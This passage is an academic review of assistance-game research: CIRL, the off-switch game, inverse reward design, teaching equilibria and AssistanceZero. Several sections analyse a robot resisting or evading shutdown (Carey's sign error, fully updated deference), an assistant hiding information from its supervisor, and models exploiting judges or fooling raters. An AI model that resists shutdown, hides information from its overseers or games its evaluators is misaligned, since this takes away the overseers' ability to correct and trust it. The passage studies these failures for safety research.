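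The other two assumptions can also fail. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may rationally avoid evidence because the evidence might be misleading. Designers could refuse to build such risk-averse agents, but Neth considers this a drawback, because many people are risk-averse and may want machines that act accordingly. An agent may also rationally avoid evidence if it doubts that it will process the evidence correctly, and a real agent would have reason to doubt this because exact updating is computationally intractable.

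*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage a programming error can do in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the basic assistance game. In its example, R can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference of H's that R has to infer. The programmers have a 10 percent chance of having made a sign error, which leads R to value the risky action at either 2 or 54. With this error, R takes the risky action whatever H orders. It also ignores an order to shut down partway through, because nothing it could learn about H's preference would make stopping look better. In 5 percent of cases H loses 50, which outweighs anything H could gain in the rest.

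If the programmers instead hard-code R to obey shutdown orders, H can order the safe action and stop any robot that starts the risky one, which gives H an expected utility of 0.9. But a faulty robot may still find a way to avoid the situation in which the switch works. Rewarding R for shutting down leads it to switch itself off unprompted. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose makes it indifferent to shutdown, so even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch gives it reason to do so.

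Carey concludes that designers need a small, verifiable shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. He thinks such a system could fit within Hadfield-Menell's framework. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. Thornley's proposal needs no uncertainty about the goal. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes it, the agent would have incomplete preferences and be neutral between running for a longer time and a shorter one.

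Even a robot without programming errors might defer only for a while. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a machine that considers three goals equally likely and starts to pursue the first. When its programmers reach for the off switch, it infers that the first goal is wrong. Shutting down then looks better than pursuing a compromise between the other two, because the programmers know which one is right. But the machine could also resist shutdown, learn the right goal by studying people, and then pursue that goal. If it expects to be able to do this, it has a reason to resist now.

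Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the off switch is R's only source of information in their model, and that with other sources, R might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the worked example, if R could learn θ without losing any reward, it would get 1.2, the same as from waiting for a perfect H and more than from waiting for an H who makes mistakes.

If R's initial beliefs allow for H's true goal and R learns that goal correctly, R is still doing what H wants when it stops deferring. The objection is strongest when R becomes sure of a wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays an exchange between Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell argued that giving a machine a rule for learning human values is real progress, just as writing a correct square-root algorithm is progress over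 guessing the root of a trillion-digit number, and that the machine would still let people switch it off. Yudkowsky agreed that a good learning rule is probably much simpler than a full description of human values. But he replied that if the rule is wrong, the machine will extract what it needs from people and then pursue the wrong goal, and that letting them shut it down is never its best option.

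Russell is right that designing a learning rule is easier than writing a complete list of values. But Yudkowsky, in his reply, points out a serious gap. A machine has the least incentive to defer when it is confident and wrong, which is when people most need an off switch.

So far, H has known everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider what happens when R has private information. In their example, R has some code for deleting H's files and knows which version of the operating system it suits. Only H knows which version the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

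| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| H has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| H has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If R always asks, H should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if R runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. R therefore sometimes acts without asking, for H's benefit, even though H is perfectly rational.

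Garber and colleagues prove that R can always defer without loss if H knows everything R knows. When H knows less than that, giving H more information can make R defer less, and so can letting the two exchange limited messages. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. Two of these conditions are that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily.

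Developers do not build today's language models to maximize expected utility under an explicit belief about the user's goal, so tests of whether those models resist shutdown provide little evidence for or against the theorems.

### Treating a proxy as evidence

The off-switch game assumes that R is uncertain about the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors, introduces a method of the same name for producing that uncertainty. Designers still write a proxy objective, but R treats it as evidence about what they want, taking into account the development environment in which they wrote and tested it.

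Proxies remain useful because people often cannot demonstrate good behavior directly. For example, nobody can steer a seven-jointed robot arm by controlling each motor, but a person can specify points for the arm to pass through and let software control the motors.

Suppose that H's true utility is a weighted sum of features, such as the amounts of grass and dirt that R crosses, with true weights w. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that R collects when it optimizes the proxy in the development environment. Hadfield-Menell assumes that

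P(proxy | w, environment) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

The better the behavior that a proxy produces in that environment, the more likely H is to write it. As before, β sets how reliable H is. R then works backward with Bayes' rule:

P(w | proxy, environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is R's initial belief, and Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every proxy H could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops R from favoring weights merely because they give all behavior high reward. Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for each possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell uses approximations, one of which samples the proxies.

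If the development environment contains no lava, φ̃ contains no lava either, and every possible weight on lava explains the proxy equally well. R's belief about the weight on lava therefore does not change, whatever weight the proxy gives lava. The same reasoning applies to the coffee robot and its black-market suppliers.

Doubt alone does not make R careful. Suppose R thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −5, 0 or +5. The average is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected utility will cross the lava to save a step. In the off-switch game R could ask, but here H has already written the proxy and left. Hadfield-Menell therefore has R plan for the worst case. R draws a sample of weights from its belief and chooses

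the route with the highest value of min over sampled w of [w·φ(route)]

R scores each route using whichever sampled weights make it look worst. Lava now counts as −5, so R goes around it. Because only differences in utility matter, R also needs a common reference point to compare sets of weights. One option is to give its starting position the same value under every set, so that R tends to stay put when it is very unsure.

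This approximates impact minimization, but R would also avoid new terrain that H would have liked. The planner no longer maximizes expected utility, so Theorem 11 does not directly cover it.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid where R should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass where possible and avoid lava. The development maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, which the designer had not anticipated. Hadfield-Menell compared how often robots using inverse reward design and a robot that optimized the proxy literally ran into lava.

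In the simplest version, R could recognize lava, but the proxy had been designed for environments without it. In another, R had two sensors that always agreed during development, and the proxy used only the first. Lava then registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot could mistake it for a target, while the cautious robot headed for places that both sensors identified as targets. In both versions, R entered lava less often when it used inverse reward design.

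In two harder versions, R no longer had a lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. In one, the designer fitted a proxy directly to these numbers, using samples of the three familiar terrains, and the results were similar to those in the simpler versions. In the other, the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and all the methods did worse. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labeled it as a target, which hid the difference that should have made R cautious.

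R therefore needs to perceive that something is new, even if nobody has told it what that thing is. The test was also fairly favorable in other ways, since its maps closely resembled the development maps apart from the lava, and R could usually find a route like those it had taken before. Hadfield-Menell also chose the planning method after trying six combinations on the two simpler versions, so the results on those versions may somewhat overstate how well it works.

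### One proxy for each environment

The same inference lets H correct or extend a proxy over time. H can write a separate proxy for each environment, and R looks for weights that explain them all:

P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | w, environment 2) × …

H then has to get the trade-offs right in only one environment at a time. Hadfield-Menell, working with Ratner and Dragan, compared this with asking people to write a single proxy that worked in every environment.

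Participants saw the path that R should take and adjusted one slider per feature until R took a similar path. The researchers then measured regret in 100 new environments. Regret is the utility lost because R planned with the inferred goal instead of the true one. For the separate proxies, R planned with the average of its belief, so these studies did not test worst-case planning.

In the first study, 30 people worked with five grid worlds. Writing separate proxies took less time and led to lower regret than writing a single proxy, and participants rated it easier (5.49 against 2.35 on a seven-point scale). Regret was still lower with separate proxies when the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single proxy, so the inference method alone does not explain the difference. Everyone wrote the separate proxies first, and Hadfield-Menell notes that practice may have helped the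 single proxy, though tiredness could have hurt it.

A second study had 60 people guide a simulated robot arm around a table, a vase and a person. This time the researchers balanced the order, and separate proxies again did better on time, regret and ease of use.

Three follow-up studies in grid worlds, with 80 people each, found limits to the advantage:

- **Number of environments.** Separate proxies saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. They still led to lower regret and higher ratings.
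- **Features in each environment.** Separate proxies did better when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two, the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, each environment was about as hard as the whole problem.
- **Difficulty of each environment.** When few settings of the sliders produced the right path in each environment, separate proxies no longer led to significantly lower regret.

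These studies show that people can convey a goal more easily in pieces, but not that they would notice what a proxy leaves out, because participants were copying a path that already reflected the true goal. In the last study, environments where only a few sets of weights produced the correct path were generally harder for people but led to lower regret overall. R learns more about what H wants from a proxy that produces the correct path when few others would.

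## How human and machine can cooperate when only the human knows the goal

In the models so far, the human, H, behaves according to a fixed formula, and the robot, R, infers the goal from that behavior. But people change how they behave when someone is learning from them. Someone showing a new colleague how to make coffee will slow down, explain each step and point out where the spare beans are. In his fifth and sixth chapters, Hadfield-Menell treats H as a player who can anticipate R's reasoning and act accordingly.

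### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using plain inverse reinforcement learning for assistance. The first is that a robot that adopted the human's goals as its own would want coffee for itself, when it should want the human to have coffee. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximizing the human's utility, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the human acts efficiently, as if the robot weren't there, even though making coffee efficiently is often a poor way to teach the robot.

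Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) addresses both flaws. A CIRL game consists of:

- a set S of world states, which both players can see
- a set of actions for each player, A_H and A_R
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible goals θ
- a single utility function U(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same amount
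- starting probabilities for the state and the goal, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

The game begins with a randomly chosen state and a goal that stays fixed throughout, and only H sees the goal. In each round, both players see the state and choose actions, and each sees what the other did. Neither player gets extra reward for teaching or learning, so they teach or learn only when doing so raises their shared reward.

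A strategy is a best response if no other strategy does better against the other player's strategy. Hadfield-Menell calls a pair of strategies a pedagogic equilibrium when each is a best response to the other.

### Performing and teaching

In his main example, a human, H, and a robot, R, make paperclips and staples. H first makes two items in any mix, and R then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to H and each staple 1 − θ. R initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

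Suppose R assumes that H makes whatever is worth most at that moment. If H makes two staples, R will make 90 more, and if H makes one of each, R will make 50 of each. Let θ be 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to H and one of each is worth 1, so H would make two staples if H ignored R. R's 90 staples would then be worth 45.9. If H instead makes one of each, H gives up 0.02, but R's output is worth 50.

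H gains by making one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. H therefore has a reason to violate R's assumption (Theorem 14). R's replies are still the best responses to H's new behavior, so the two strategies form a pedagogic equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell concludes that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if they lose some reward by doing so.

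Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how much this could matter in a simulated grid world. H steered for the first half of each run while R watched. R then started from a random square and acted alone. Rewards depended on the distance to 3 or 10 known points, and R had to infer how much H liked or disliked each one. One version of H simply collected as much reward as possible. The other chose the path with the highest value of

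φ(path)·w − η × ‖φ_w − φ(path)‖²

Here w is H's true weights and φ(path) is the path's feature totals. φ_w is the totals that R would expect, on average, from someone with those weights, and η sets how much H cares about matching them. The researchers tested both versions on the same 500 random goals and measured R's regret:

| | H maximizes reward | H teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 features | 11.3 | 0.2 |
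| 10 features | 16.1 | 4.3 |

In one run, the reward-maximizing H went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so R learned little about anywhere else. The teaching H visited both good areas. With 10 features, teaching cut regret by almost three-quarters but reduced the error in R's estimate of the rewards only from 15.3 to 13.3, so it seems mainly to have conveyed what R needed to act well.

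The teacher in this experiment was a program that knew exactly how R learned, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what people would achieve. Regret was lowest when R expected H to be moderately reliable. If R expected near-perfect behavior, it predicted the same path for too many goals, so H could not signal the difference between them.

### Making the game cheaper to solve

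Games in which both players have private information are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player has to track what the other believes. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell imagines a coordinator who sees everything both players see but doesn't know θ. In each round, the coordinator gives R an action and H a rule that lists what to do for each possible goal.

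The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with θ as part of the hidden state, and the coordinator can reproduce any pair of strategies in the original game (Theorem 16). R can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, and H needs only these and θ (Theorem 17).

The difficulty is the number of rules. With |A_H| actions and |Θ| goals, H has |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules, and the coordinator has to combine each with every action R can take. In a cooking game with three ingredients and the option to wait, each player has four actions. Two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 combinations per round (the dissertation says 32, apparently by mistake), and six recipes give 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384.

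Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through these rules. Any complete plan for R already specifies how R will respond to each thing H might do. Since H knows θ, the planner can calculate H's best action for each goal directly. They therefore changed the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a plan now from its value one step later, by adding a maximum over H's actions:

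V(s; θ) = max over a_H of [U(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × (expected value of V′(s′; θ))]

V is the value of R's plan if the goal is θ, and V′ is the value of what that plan prescribes after H takes action a_H. The planner now has to consider only R's four actions, and the solution is still optimal. Replacing the maximum with an average over H's likely actions extends the method to a noisily rational H.

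With two ingredients and three recipes, the new method cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. These are toy problems, but their solutions showed what optimal teaching looks like.

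### When R expects a teacher

In the cooking game, which Hadfield-Menell calls ChefWorld, a sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat. Tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Each player can prepare one portion per round. R starts with meat, which both recipes need. An H who ignores R might start with bread, but both recipes need that too, so R would learn little about which dish H wants.

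In the optimal equilibrium, H prepares tomatoes to ask for soup and does nothing to ask for a sandwich. Although doing nothing looks wasteful, R can infer from it that H wants a sandwich, because H would have prepared tomatoes for soup. The two then add the bread together in the next round.

What if R expects a teacher but meets someone who only maximizes reward? Malik and colleagues tested this with three ingredients and four recipes. When both the actual H and the H that R expected were fully rational, the pair made the right meal this often:

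| | R expects teaching | R expects no teaching |
|---|---|---|
| H teaches | 100% | 100% |
| H does not teach | 74% | 70% |

Success falls when H doesn't teach, but R's mistaken expectation is not to blame, since a robot with the right expectation did no better. (It should in fact do at least as well, because its strategy is the best response to this H. The difference of four points is probably noise.)

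Hadfield-Menell explains that even a teacher in ChefWorld has to help make the meal. Tomatoes are evidence of soup whether or not H is trying to teach, so R's interpretation is roughly right in both cases. Teaching also protected the pair against human error. When R expected a rational teacher but H was only noisily rational, they succeeded 96 percent of the time if H taught and 36 percent if H didn't.

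Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, who knew which of the two robots was designed to expect teaching. That robot clearly outperformed the other only on the hardest version of the task, which had five recipes, but 10 of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people teach without being asked, though most of the participants were young men with technical backgrounds and the task lasted only two rounds.

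### Helping someone who is still learning

So far H has known the goal, but in Chapter 6 H has to learn it from experience. Suppose H likes either coffee or tea but doesn't yet know which, and making a drink reduces H's reward by 0.1. A robot that assumes H already knows will watch H make one drink and serve that drink from then on. It will be wrong half the time, so H gets an average reward of 0.5 a day. A better robot serves a drink on the first day so that H can learn whether they like it, watches what H makes on the second, and serves that from the third day on, which gives H a reward of 1 a day from then on.

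The general model is the assistive multi-armed bandit. It has several options, or "arms" (after the levers on slot machines), each with an unknown average reward. In each round the human suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another one, and only the human sees the reward.

If H most often suggests the arm with the best record so far, R can make sure the pair almost always ends up pulling the best arm (Theorem 23). R usually pulls the arm that H has suggested most, but it occasionally tries the others so that H learns about them. Without this exploration, the pair can get stuck on a bad arm forever (Theorem 25).

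Hadfield-Menell simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds. One simulated H suggested the arm with the best record 90 percent of the time and a random arm otherwise. A robot trained to help this H raised the total reward by 2.13, but a robot trained to assume that H already knew the best arm lowered it by 3.95. The first robot also helped three other kinds of imperfect learners, so R can sometimes help even if its model of how H learns is not exactly right.

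### One code, two readings

The learner who gained most from help used a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift. If the last pull gave a reward, H suggests the same arm again; otherwise, H suggests a different one. On its own, this strategy never stops making mistakes. But R knows which arm it pulled last, so it can infer from H's next suggestion whether that arm gave a reward. R can then use the best known bandit strategy as if it saw the rewards itself (Theorem 26). In the simulations, the pair's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help.

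Now suppose R reads the code backward, assuming that H repeats a suggestion after a bad result and switches after a good one. Suppose also that coffee always gives H a good result, with a reward of 1, and tea always gives a bad one, with a reward of 0.

| Day | R serves | Reward | H's next suggestion | R's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee | 1 | Coffee | Coffee was bad |
| 2 | Tea | 0 | Coffee | Tea was good |
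| 3 | Tea | 0 | Coffee | Tea was good |

From then on, R serves tea every day while H keeps asking for coffee. H's total reward over ten days is 1. It would have been 10 with a robot that read the code correctly or one that simply obeyed.

If H used the reversed code, this robot would be ideal and the other one disastrous. Each code forms an optimal equilibrium with the robot that reads it correctly. Because R alone decides what H drinks, H's suggestions matter only as signals, and the payoffs favor neither code. R could therefore solve the game perfectly and still not know which solution H is using.

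In ChefWorld, the usefulness of the ingredients largely determines what H's actions mean. Hadfield-Menell restores some of this connection by letting H's choices take effect, either by having the players take turns or by having R decide when to let H choose. Under the reversed code, H would then have to give up a good drink to signal that it was good, which makes the code unattractive. However, H has to do more of the work, and win-stay-lose-shift becomes less useful.

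In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend robots that expect people to teach them. In their example, a person and a robot each have one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks on the side, and shape B needs one on the side and one on top. A robot that expects no teaching starts with probability b for shape A. If the person places a block on the side, that probability rises to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is below 1/3, it stays below 1/2, so nothing the person does can get the robot to build shape A. A robot that expects teaching takes a block on the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B, so a person who teaches can always get the right shape without giving anything up.

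They argue that this robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, but their own example shows that responding strongly to people helps only if the robot interprets them correctly. Suppose b is 0.2 and the person doesn't teach. Someone who wants shape B will then place the block on the side half the time, and the robot will wrongly conclude that they want A. It builds the right shape in 60 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for the robot that expects no teaching. If the person does teach, the figures are 100 and 80 percent.

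### Changing goals, larger problems and hidden information

A human and a robot could also learn a code together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which H's preference can change every round. The players start without a shared language, but the assistant sees the reward after each round, which R never does in the assistive bandit. A robot that kept serving tea when H wanted something else would therefore see from the rewards that something was wrong.

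Their algorithms eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. H must also follow a demanding algorithm, changing strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The sequence of preferences cannot depend on what the assistant does, so the guarantee does not cover assistants that change what people want.

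In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a larger assistance game in the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant can both place and break blocks to build a house, but only the person sees the plan. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search for good moves.

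AssistanceZero built about 26 percent of the house when working with a simulated person and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 percent. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The players were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

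Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of human behavior, based partly on recordings of five people, and trained the assistant to respond to it. This let them avoid searching for a pedagogic equilibrium and choosing among codes, but the assistant's performance depends on how well the model matches the people it will work with.

"AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games" presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. That method can reward a model for fooling people, and it gives the model little reason to ask what they want. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on the human's true goal. The paper does not test the two methods against each other, because people would have to judge single Minecraft moves, such as a step to the left, and that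 is hard to do. For language models, it proposes that one model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The judge's verdict would be only a proxy for the user's goal, so an assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

CIRL also assumes that both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption, which makes the game as hard to solve as the general problem that CIRL had avoided. They also find that an assistant with exactly the right goal may sometimes do best by hiding information from H.

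An assistant might hide the prices on a menu so that the human's choice shows which dish they like best. It no longer has this reason if the human can tell it their preference directly. An assistant may also hide details that would lead a noisily rational human to make more mistakes, or use what it hides to signal something only it knows. A supervisor who catches an assistant hiding information therefore can't conclude from that alone that its goal is wrong, which makes real deception harder to identify.

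### Hadfield-Menell's own agenda

Several of these limits appear in the dissertation's chapter on future work. Hadfield-Menell wants models of people who have limited memory and planning ability and whose preferences change or contradict each other. He also asks how much people must know about their own goals, and how well they must be able to communicate them, before aligning a machine with those goals makes sense.

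On the machine's side, Hadfield-Menell suggests training methods that penalize overestimates of reward more than underestimates. Overestimates do more damage because an optimizer chooses whatever its model rates highest. This training might provide some of the caution of inverse reward design on problems where that method takes too much computation. He also proposes design tools that would turn statements of preference into working behavior, with human oversight as part of the process.

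Hadfield-Menell names two applications as tests. A home robot would have to plan over long periods with noisy sensors while its owners disagree about the thermostat setting. A recommendation system would have to serve many groups at once on platforms with billions of posts. He asks how such a system could detect where it needs human oversight.
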